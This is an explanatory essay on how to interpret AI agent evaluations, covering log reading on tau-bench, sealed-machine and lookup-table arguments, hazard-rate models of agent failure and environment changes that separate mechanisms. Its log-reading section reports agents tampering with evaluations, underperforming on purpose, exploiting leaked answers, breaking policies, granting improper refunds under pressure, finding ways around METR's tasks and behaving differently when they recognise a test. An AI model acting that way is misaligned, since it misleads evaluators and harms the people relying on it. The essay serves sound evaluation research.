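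- The model may have too little computation. Many models fail a problem if they have to answer immediately but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.
- Another process in the model may interfere. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, have learned a general method while memorised answers still impaired their results on new problems.

Millière and Rathkopf's test for an auxiliary factor is causal. A failure doesn't count against the competence if it comes from a part of the system that plays no role when the system succeeds. The rule is sensible but hard to apply from pass and fail marks alone, because the evaluator has to know how the system succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf say that the most direct way to check is to look inside the model.

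People can disagree about what an ability includes. One kind of analogy puzzle asks what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles, but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool that runs code. Experiments can show whether counting causes the failures, but whether a solver who can't count to the right letter has failed at analogy depends on how analogy is defined.

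If an agent fails to repair a program because a software package is missing, the failure is weak evidence about its ability when it had no permission to install anything. If the agent could have installed the package and didn't think of it, the failure should count, because solving such problems is part of a programmer's job. The harness can provide a working file editor and still leave the repair to the agent, but if it provides a copy of the finished patch, a pass doesn't show that the agent could have made the repair itself.

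How to interpret a result often depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that will use a model in one harness needs to know how the two perform together, and an ability that the harness never brings out is useless to it. Someone assessing whether a model could help with cyberattacks has to be more cautious about treating a failure as a lack of ability, because an attacker may build a better harness.

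People also tend to forgive human errors more readily. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The maintainers' review avoided this by including the 47 human repairs. Without them, readers might have compared the models with an imaginary programmer whose work maintainers always accept.

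### Reading the record of each run

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read an agent's logs (its inputs, trajectory and graded output) before trusting a score. They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks, checked their findings against reports from safety organisations, and sorted the problems by the inference each one undermines.

| Inference | What can undermine it |
|---|---|
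| From a high score to ability | Looked-up answers; shortcuts; tampering with the evaluation |
| From a low score to a lack of ability | Deliberate underperformance; missing or faulty tools; grading faults; refusals marked as failures |
| From ability to usefulness | A poor harness; tight limits on time or budget; one recurring obstacle, such as pop-ups on websites; useful partial progress that earns no marks; correct work of low quality |
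| From ability to safe use | Costly actions; broken rules; dangerous reasoning behind an acceptable result |

They place the first two rows under internal validity, the third under external validity (whether the ability carries over to real use) and the last under safety evaluation. Which category a row belongs in depends partly on what the evaluator claims. A tight token budget undermines a claim about hacking ability in general. If the evaluator makes a claim only about one model with that harness and budget, the measurement is sound but may not apply to an attacker with more money.

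The paper proposes four principles for reading logs:

1. Decide which inference to check, because this determines the burden of proof. A few confirmed cases of a deleted database are enough to show a danger, whereas a claim that some behaviour predicts failure requires careful counting.
2. Make sure that the logs contain everything relevant. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing its full instructions.
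3. Write an explicit rule for labelling the behaviour, refine it on examples, and compare the labels with human judgements on other runs.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in fails. If agents take shortcuts almost only in runs that fail anyway, the shortcuts aren't inflating the score. A claim about causes needs an experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which more capable agents did worse. They then used language models to judge whether a failed run should have passed, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors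 in the database, tools or grading, including a tool for cabin upgrades that changed only the price.

Without the faulty tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure was about half the corrected one. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The size of the correction deserves some caution, however, because the labelling rule skipped every run that the grader had passed. The search could therefore find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, and removing the tasks it flagged could hardly have lowered the score.

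The logs also showed a weakness that the pass^5 scores had hidden. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something that the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a difference that large would worry an airline, because customers would soon learn to keep pushing.

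### Is it worth the trouble?

An unexpected solution still counts as a success if it is legitimate. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that passed by using a leaked answer won't have one when a customer reports a new fault. An agent can also break rules while completing a task. On one benchmark for web agents, nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a policy violation.

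Better benchmarks would remove some of the need for log analysis, since a careful designer could have caught most of the faults in τ-bench. But Kirgis and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways around METR's tasks even though METR is an experienced evaluator, which supports their doubt.

The most serious difficulty is that log readers make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues compared language models' verdicts with their own manual review. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also 12 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty tasks and nine sound ones. A correction based on a language model's unchecked verdicts could therefore introduce as many errors as it removes. Human reviewers didn't fully agree either. A team at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks, and the two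 teams reached the same verdict on 41 of them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is still much easier than completing the task. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs, but they don't claim that such reading is sufficient. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, and a log of the test can't show how.

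Reading an agent's traces can suggest why it failed, but testing that explanation can require running the task again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to understand why both models had scored below 1%. OpenAI says this analysis inspired it to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, where it also saw the model dwell on each move and make little progress. At first this looked like a lack of ability, but a closer look led OpenAI to suspect the harness. It could test that suspicion only by changing the settings and rerunning the games.

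## Can performance data reveal the mechanism that produced them?

Even after an evaluator has removed the faulty tasks, blocked the shortcuts and read the logs, so that every pass reflects a real ability to do the work, the evaluator may still not know how the agent does it. Mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists faced the same problem with sealed machines and human minds long before AI agents existed. They found cases in which no amount of performance data can identify the mechanism, but they also worked out what an experimenter has to know or measure to make progress.

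### Moore's sealed machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines*, Moore (1956) asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step, the experimenter chooses an input, and the machine moves to a state that depends on its previous state and the input. The experimenter sees only the output that each state produces.

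If the experimenter doesn't know how many states the machine might have, no finite experiment can identify it. Moore proved that for every machine and every finite experiment there is another machine that would have given the same results, although some further experiment could tell the two apart. One way to build such a machine is to add enough states to count the steps, so that it copies the original until the experiment is over and then behaves differently.

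A machine with few states can't count very far, so a known limit on the number of states rules this trick out. Moore showed that if two states of an n-state machine behave differently, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. An experimenter who knows the maximum number of states can therefore identify the machine in a finite number of steps, if inputs can take it from any state to any other. Without that condition, one wrong input could make some states permanently unreachable. Even when the experimenter can identify the machine, the result is only the smallest set of states and transitions that accounts for its behaviour. Many larger or differently built machines would always behave the same way.

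A finite experiment can also be impractically long. A lock with two buttons might open only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. It needs only 21 states, one for each stage of the sequence, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Someone who knows the lock has at most 21 states may therefore still have to press buttons more than a million times to tell it from a dummy that never opens.

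The limit is no practical help for an AI agent, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token inputs. Researchers have to narrow down the possible mechanisms in some other way, such as by assuming that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, as in later theorems. Moore's experimenter also has far better data than someone who reads a success rate, because he chooses every input and sees every output.

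Evaluators who record every action can at least test a guess about how an agent behaves. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an algorithm for testing a hypothesis that gives the probability of each possible action at each step. The algorithm samples actions from these probabilities, scores them alongside the agent's real actions, and rejects the hypothesis if the scores differ too much. This is more demanding than choosing the best of several hypotheses, since all of them may be wrong. But the hypothesis covers only how likely each action is after a given history, so the test can't distinguish between two programs that choose actions with the same probabilities, even if they work differently. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also point out that their test is passive, meaning that it uses whatever situations arise and doesn't seek out ones that would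 expose a wrong hypothesis.

### A machine that looks up every reply

A long enough experiment could always tell Moore's rival machines apart, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine for which even that wouldn't work. Programmers start with every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite. The programmers keep only the sequences that read as conversations in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way for the hour.

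The machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so even knowing what a system would do in every situation isn't enough to tell whether its behaviour is intelligent.

Block answers the objection that he has merely redefined "intelligent" with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who found out would stop calling Jones a genius, and nobody would think they had changed what "genius" means. Block also doesn't require a system to think the way people do, and he would call Martians intelligent even if they reasoned by quite different methods. He excludes only certain kinds of processing,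 such as replaying other people's answers.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami's reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the process behind it. The two disagree about what intelligence is, but whichever is right, Block's example is useful to someone trying to find out how a system works, because in it two very different processes give the same replies.

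A lookup table of whole conversations is also possible only in principle. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a conversation with 30 such turns would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a real computer that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever a stranger brings up can't be looking up whole conversations. A limit on size, like Moore's limit on the number of states, lets us rule out a mechanism from behaviour alone.

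A system could get a perfect score on a fixed benchmark of 500 repair tasks by pure retrieval, since a table of the answers needs only 500 entries. The argument that such a table would be too large is useful only when the evaluator can draw on far more tasks than the system could have stored.

### One at a time or both at once

Psychologists have had trouble identifying mechanisms from ordinary laboratory data. When people search their memory for an item, they might check the remembered items one after another (serial processing) or all at the same time (parallel processing). Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call the two "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment, even though they seem as different as two mechanisms could be.

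In 1966, Saul Sternberg found that reaction times in such a search rose in a straight line with the number of items. This looked like strong evidence for serial processing, in which people check one item at a time, since each extra item would add the same amount of time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that the straight line did rule out some parallel processes, in which people check all the items at once. If each check takes a random time, the average wait for the slowest one grows by less with each added item, which doesn't fit a straight line. For example, when the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 second, the average wait is 1 second for one item, 1.5 for two, 1.83 for three and 2.08 for four.

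But this calculation assumes that checking several items at once doesn't slow any of them down. Drop the assumption, and a parallel process can imitate a serial one exactly. Say that a serial process checks two items in random order, at a rate of v, so that each takes 1/v on average. The probability density for finishing a particular item first, at time t₁, and the other at time t₂ is

½ × v e^(−v t₁) × v e^(−v(t₂ − t₁)) = ½ v² e^(−v t₂)

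A parallel process with the same total capacity checks both items from the start, each at a rate of v/2. When one is finished, the other gets all the capacity and continues at a rate of v. The probability density is now

(v/2) e^(−v t₁/2) × e^(−v t₁/2) × v e^(−v(t₂ − t₁)) = ½ v² e^(−v t₂)

Here the middle factor is the probability that the other item is still unfinished at t₁. The two results are identical for every pair of finishing times, not just on average, so more trials wouldn't help.

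Psychologists knew about this mimicry by the early 1970s, but Townsend complains that many kept inferring serial processing from straight lines. Some said that the serial explanation was simpler, to which he replies that simplicity is hard to measure and often depends on who is judging. Others said they were only describing the process as if it were serial, but he warns that people soon come to treat such a convention as fact. A straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line is much more informative, because under certain conditions it is strong evidence that people process the items in parallel.

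Better experiments can separate the two. One method is to find a change that slows only the first item and another that slows only the second, then make both changes together. In a simplified example, each item normally takes 100 milliseconds and each change adds 50.

| Process | No change | One change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Parallel, waits for both items | 100 | 150 | 150 |
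| Parallel, stops at the first item finished | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In the serial process, the two delays add up. In the parallel process that waits for both items, the second delay adds no time because it happens during the first. If the process can stop as soon as either item is finished, it takes longer only when both items are delayed.

The method assumes that each change affects only its own item. If both items draw on the same limited capacity, slowing one can delay the other, and the delays can add up as they do in a serial process. Townsend and colleagues therefore say that researchers also have to consider capacity, whether processing one item affects another, and when the search stops. Townsend also recommends using more than one method, because each relies on different assumptions.

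### Anderson and the debate over mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists argued about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as descriptions, such as "the handle is on the left of the cup". In one famous experiment, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time they took rose linearly with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed.

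Anderson (1978), in *Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle this debate. Let f be a rule that translates every mental picture into its own unique description, and let T be any operation on pictures, such as turning one by a degree. A theory that uses only descriptions can then have the operation

T* = f T f⁻¹

This means translating the description back into a picture, applying T, and translating the result into a description again. The description theory now predicts everything that the picture theory predicts. More generally, an experiment can only test a form of storage together with the processes that use it, and a theorist can usually change one to make up for a change in the other. Anderson thought that physiological evidence might decide the question.

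An important objection from Hayes-Roth (1979) and Pylyshyn (1979) was that the construction shows how to copy an existing theory, not that there is a second theory worth taking seriously. The description theory in the formula gets its predictions by running the picture theory as an intermediate step. It also needs extra steps, and there is no reason these should always take the same amount of time. Pylyshyn argued that a good model of the mind has to match more than the mind's inputs and outputs, such as its intermediate steps and how much harder it finds one problem than another.

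These objections are convincing against the claim that all theories are equally good. Someone who has to invent a new translation for each experiment has a worse theory than someone who predicted the results. But the objections don't solve the problem, because the additional evidence still needs interpreting. A longer reaction time may mean more steps or slower ones, as the serial and parallel example shows.

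Anderson later proposed, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), explaining behaviour by asking what would work best in a person's environment, given their goals and some limits on computation, with as few assumptions as possible about the mechanism. He and Lael Schooler applied this idea to forgetting in 1991. They found that the longer it has been since a word appeared in a *New York Times* headline, the less likely it is to appear the next day, and that this decline resembles the way people's memories fade. This pattern of forgetting makes sense if memory keeps available the information people are likely to need, whatever mechanism the brain uses.

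Someone who knows what an AI agent's developers trained it to do can often predict its behaviour on familiar tasks without knowing anything about its internal processes. But the prediction depends on the agent being well adapted to those tasks. When the environment changes, two agents that were equally well adapted to the original one may behave differently, and an experimenter can use such changes to tell them apart.

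### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

Researchers have recently tried to infer something about how AI agents fail from their success rates at different task lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) asks why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't always do a sixteen-hour one. He answers that the agent has to complete both eight-hour halves. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first half, and then a 50% chance of completing the second, it has a 25% chance of completing the whole task.

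Ord's proposal borrows the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The hazard rate here is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. These are minutes of skilled-human working time, as in METR's time horizons. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

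S(t) = e^(−ht)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, as with a radioactive element, and it determines every other horizon. For example,

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord thought a constant hazard might be a clue to the mechanism. We would expect it if a long task were a chain of many small ones that the agent must all get right, and if agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. He said the pattern was only suggestive and might not hold for other tasks.

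The early evidence for the half-life model was mixed. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is reasonably close given how noisy the data were. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), an early version of METR's paper on time horizons, reported that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about one-third.

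The half-life model's prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. Given that agent's 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the actual figure was only 27 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The number λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with most leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Newer models had a better λ, but k showed no clear trend.

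Ord gave up the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since, as he points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. When k is below 1, an agent succeeds more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

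### Two horizons from one curve

It is tempting to calculate k directly from the two horizons of Opus 4.5. With a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322 to the power of 1/k, which gives

k = ln 0.322 ÷ ln(27/289) ≈ 0.48

This curve passes through both points exactly, but that is not evidence for it, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two points of this kind.

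METR reads both horizons off the one logistic curve it fits to an agent's results, so they aren't separate measurements. The 27 minutes comes from that curve, not from a count of how often Opus 4.5 completed tasks of that length. A few unexpected failures on short tasks, or successes on long ones, would flatten the whole curve and widen the gap between the two horizons.

In METR's curve, the gap between the horizons depends only on the slope, β, which is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length of the task doubles:

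50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 2^(ln 4 ÷ β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite. At that slope, the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues reported. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about 0.41.

These slopes and Hamilton's estimates of k largely measure the same steepness in the same data. At the 50% point, a Weibull curve is as steep as a logistic curve with β = 2k(ln 2)², or about 0.96k. A constant hazard (k = 1) would therefore give a slope of about 0.96, well above METR's average of 0.6. That average corresponds to a k of about 0.62, and Ord describes Hamilton's estimates as clustering around 0.6.

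Ord expected the wide gap between Opus 4.5's horizons to show up as an unusually low k, closer to the human value, but when Hamilton added the model, its k was similar to that of other agents. Ord calls this puzzling and suspects noise, since there is little data on any one model. The horizons and k may also come from different runs, because Hamilton updated his analysis in February 2026, after METR had released new data. METR has since replaced the original task suite, so the horizons of 27 and 289 minutes are not current estimates.

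The choice of curve matters a lot for anyone who needs high reliability. All the curves below have a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 min | 44 min | 4 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 44 min | 13 min | 15 s |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 min | 6 min | 2.5 s |
| Logistic, β = 0.41 | 27 min | 7 min | 7 s |

METR's data can't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves are almost the same in the middle of the range, but Ord notes that when each is fitted separately to the data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000. He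 considers the Weibull a more natural account of how agents fail, and Ord slightly prefers it too, but neither claims that the data support this preference.

### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks?

Even a perfect Weibull fit wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Hamilton reads a k below 1 as a sign that they get better over time, and Ord's second title makes a similar claim. But METR's data record whether an agent passed or failed tasks of different lengths, not when in a task it failed, and a three-hour task may differ from a one-hour task in more than length.

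Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but the hazard is 0.1 per hour on half the tasks of each length and 2 per hour on the other half. The agent completes 52% of one-hour tasks, 42% of two-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 52% at one hour would mean 27% at two hours and 7% at four. The average falls more slowly because the agent fails nearly all the long, hard tasks but still completes most of the long, easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the hazard falls over time, although it stays constant on each task.

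With the right mixture, the result is exactly a Weibull curve. If H is the hazard of a randomly chosen task, then for any k between 0 and 1 there is a distribution of H (mathematicians call it a positive stable distribution) for which

average of e^(−Ht) = e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

This holds at every length t, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at each length. A Weibull curve with k = 0.48 can therefore describe tasks that are all alike and whose hazard falls as the agent works, or tasks that differ widely but each have a constant hazard. As with Townsend's two processes, we can't tell these apart by collecting more success rates of the same kind.

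Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper, in 2025, that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would make the overall hazard appear to fall. This possibility weakens the argument that later changed his mind. All the models attempted largely the same tasks, so a mixture of tasks would push k below 1 for every model. It would also explain why k stays about the same as models improve. If a better model cuts the hazard on every task by the same factor, λ increases and k doesn't change.

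The low human value has a similar explanation. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, that rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, as both Ord and Hamilton suggest. However, the data combine people of different abilities, and Ord pointed out that this could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

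Another possible explanation involves no hazard. Like agent A in the earlier example, an agent might always pass some tasks and always fail the others. If longer tasks are more often beyond its ability, its success rate will fall smoothly with length even though chance plays no part in any run. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are practically the same thing in METR's data, so this explanation is hard to rule out from the curve.

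### Repeated runs and the moment of failure

Running the same tasks several times would help distinguish the explanations, because they predict different rates at which an agent repeats its successes. For tasks at the 50% horizon, suppose that k is 0.48 and that runs of the same task are independent.

| Explanation | Two runs out of two pass | Five runs out of five pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are alike, hazard falls during a task | 25% | 3% |
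| Tasks differ, each has a constant hazard | 38% | 22% |
| Each task always passes or always fails | 50% | 50% |

If the 289-minute tasks are all alike, each run has a 50% chance of success, and the agent should pass the same task twice 25% of the time. If each task instead has its own constant hazard, doing it twice is as risky as doing a task twice as long with the same hazard, since e^(−Ht) × e^(−Ht) = e^(−2Ht). The share of 289-minute tasks that the agent passes twice should then equal its success rate on 578-minute tasks, which is 38% on the Weibull curve.

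METR's six runs per task may already provide some of the data for this comparison. The main obstacle is probably the small number of very long tasks.

Success rates from repeated runs can't fully identify the mechanism, because tasks may differ and the hazard may also fall during each one. To check whether it falls, evaluators need to know when the failed runs went wrong. Suppose an agent completes one task 64% of the time. If the hazard is constant, the agent has an 80% chance of getting through each half, so 20% of all runs should fail in the first half and 16% in the second. If the hazard falls according to k = 0.48, about 27% should fail in the first half and 9% in the second. A few hundred runs of the same task would be enough to distinguish a constant hazard from one that falls this way.

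A run rarely has an obvious moment of failure. An agent may break a program in the tenth minute and repair it in the twelfth, or misread the instructions at the start and produce nothing visibly wrong until the end. To locate the failure, an evaluator could save the state of a run at several points and restart the agent many times from each. If 60% of the restarts succeed from one point and 5% from the next, the agent made its decisive mistake between them. The evaluator would also have to estimate how much of the task a skilled person would have finished by each point, because the hazard is measured in human working time.

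Finding a constant hazard on each task still wouldn't confirm Ord's suggestion that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. One agent might make a mistake every two hours on average and never correct any. Another might make ten mistakes an hour and correct 95% of them. If the mistakes come at random, both have a hazard of 0.5 per hour and the same success rate at every task length. Their trajectories would differ, though, because the second agent's would contain many corrected mistakes.

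## How can a change in the environment tell equally successful mechanisms apart?

Herbert Simon (1969) imagined an ant whose path across a beach twists and doubles back. The ant may simply be heading for its nest and going around each pebble it meets, in which case much of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path, however, might think the ant had an elaborate plan. To find out what the ant contributes, an observer could put it on a different beach and see what changes.

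An animal's success also depends on both the animal and its surroundings, and several processes in the animal may contribute. Baum, Roessler and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical problem solving in Goffin's cockatoos*, watched three parrots learn to get a nut out of a box by removing a wheel, sliding a bar and opening a door. Two birds first succeeded in under an hour and the third in about an hour and a half, and all three soon became much faster. A bird might speed up because it works more persistently, handles the parts more skilfully or goes to the right part sooner. Baum and colleagues found that none of these alone explained the improvement. They doubt that one study, or even several, can identify the exact mechanism, but carefully chosen variations of a task can rule some mechanisms out.

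### The horse that could count

Around 1900, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trickery, and he could answer strangers even when his owner was away. Anyone judging by his success rate would have concluded that he could add.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. In one set of tests, the questioner held up cards with numbers for Hans to tap out, sometimes without having looked at them. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody did. In another set, Hans wore large blinders. He was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't.

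A horse that understood numbers would have done about equally well in all these conditions. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the count was right. He could start and stop the tapping himself by making the same movements on purpose.

Replacing the owner with a stranger also changed the environment, but a horse that can count and a horse that reads people should both pass that test, because strangers move their heads too. An experimenter usually needs some idea of the rival explanation to find a change that separates the two.

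### Learning that performance doesn't show

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day for 17 days. Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had found food from the start.

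A single meal would hardly have corrected the rats' choices all the way through the maze if they could learn only by repeating turns that had led to food. They had apparently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it, which psychologists call latent learning. The rats showed little of this knowledge for ten days, until the experimenters changed the reward.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) made a reward less appealing instead. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. When the rats had access to the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less. They must have known which food the lever produced, not just that pressing it had been rewarded.

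In this last stage the lever produced no food. Otherwise, a rat pressing out of habit could have tasted the unpleasant food and learned to stop, and it would soon have behaved like a rat that had thought ahead. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a common version of the experiment with two levers that produce different flavours. If illness simply makes the animals less hungry, they should press both levers less, but if they know which flavour each lever produces, they should avoid the one whose flavour they associate with illness.

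After a lot of training, rats may fail this test and keep pressing for food they no longer want. An experimenter who counted only the pellets earned during training could easily miss this change in mechanism.

### A small maze with three learners

Latent learning and devaluation experiments both test how an animal responds to a changed reward. Experimenters can also change the routes, for example by blocking a passage. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that the difference matters because some learners can adapt to changed rewards but not to changed routes.

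Take a maze with two doors at the start. The left door opens into room L, whose exit leads to place X, where there is a reward of 10. The right door opens into room R, whose exit leads to place Y, where there is a reward of 5. Three learners have explored the maze thoroughly:

- The habit learner stores one number for each door, which is the reward that usually follows. Researchers call this model-free learning.
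- The planner stores where each single step leads and what reward is in each place. When it has to choose, it works out the value of each door from these facts. This is model-based learning.
- The successor learner stores how often it expects to visit each later place after choosing a door, and stores the rewards separately. Researchers call its stored expectations a successor representation.

The successor learner calculates the value of a door as

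V(door) = Σ M(door, place) × R(place)

M is the expected number of visits and R is the reward. For the left door, this gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 10. In longer mazes, later visits usually count for less. The successor learner can choose quickly because it doesn't trace the route step by step, but if the route changes, its stored expectations are wrong.

All three learners go left every time and collect 10 on every run.

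Now the experimenter removes the reward at X and puts each learner directly into room L. The learner walks to X, finds nothing, and goes back to the start of the maze. In a separate test, the experimenter leaves the rewards unchanged but swaps the exits, so that room L leads to Y and room R leads to X. Each learner walks from each room to that room's new destination and then returns to the start. The table gives each learner's next choice, with its values for the left and right doors in brackets.

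| Learner | Original maze | Reward at X removed | Exits swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learner | Left (10, 5) | Left (10, 5) | Left (10, 5) |
| Planner | Left (10, 5) | Right (0, 5) | Right (5, 10) |
| Successor learner | Left (10, 5) | Right (0, 5) | Left (10, 5) |

After either change, the right door is the better choice. The habit learner doesn't adjust to either change because it hasn't gone through either door since. The successor learner takes into account that X is now empty, but after the exits are swapped it still predicts that the left door leads to X. Only the planner combines the new step with the old ones.

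The experimenter has to look at the first choice after the change, because the habit learner will eventually correct itself. Suppose that after each run, the habit learner moves its value for the door it chose 20% of the way towards the reward it found. Once X is empty, its value for the left door falls from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and then 4.1, and it switches to the right door after four empty runs. Over 100 runs, it finds a reward 96% of the time, against 100% for the planner, so the average nearly hides a mistake that is obvious on the first run.

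The table also depends on what the learners do between runs. Russek and colleagues discuss learners that rehearse remembered steps while resting. With enough rehearsal, the habit learner could update the values of both doors without going through them, and its choices would match the planner's.

### The same test with people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran this test on people. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and said which opening picture led to the larger reward. Then they saw only the later pictures. In some games the two rewards had swapped places, and in others each second picture now led to the other sequence's third picture. Finally, they rated the opening pictures again, without having seen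 where these now led.

People changed their preferences both when the rewards swapped places and when the connections changed, but more when the rewards swapped. Habit learners would have adjusted to neither change, planners equally to both, and successor learners only to the new rewards. Momennejad and colleagues could explain the results with a combination of planning and a successor representation. People also took longer to answer after the connections changed, as one would expect if they then had to plan more.

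But a planner could also produce this pattern if it learned new routes more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. In the small maze, this planner would respond correctly to the missing reward, but after walking once through each swapped exit, it would still give each old route a 70% chance. It would value the left door at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 and the right door at 6.5, so it would go left, like the successor learner. After a second walk through each exit, the values would be 7.45 and 7.55, and it would go right.

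Momennejad and colleagues tested this alternative in their second experiment. People moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards, and in one game a large new reward appeared in a room that they could already reach but had been avoiding. The routes had not changed, so a planner that was only slow to learn routes should have had no trouble. A successor learner would struggle because its expectations about where it will end up depend on the choices it used to make.

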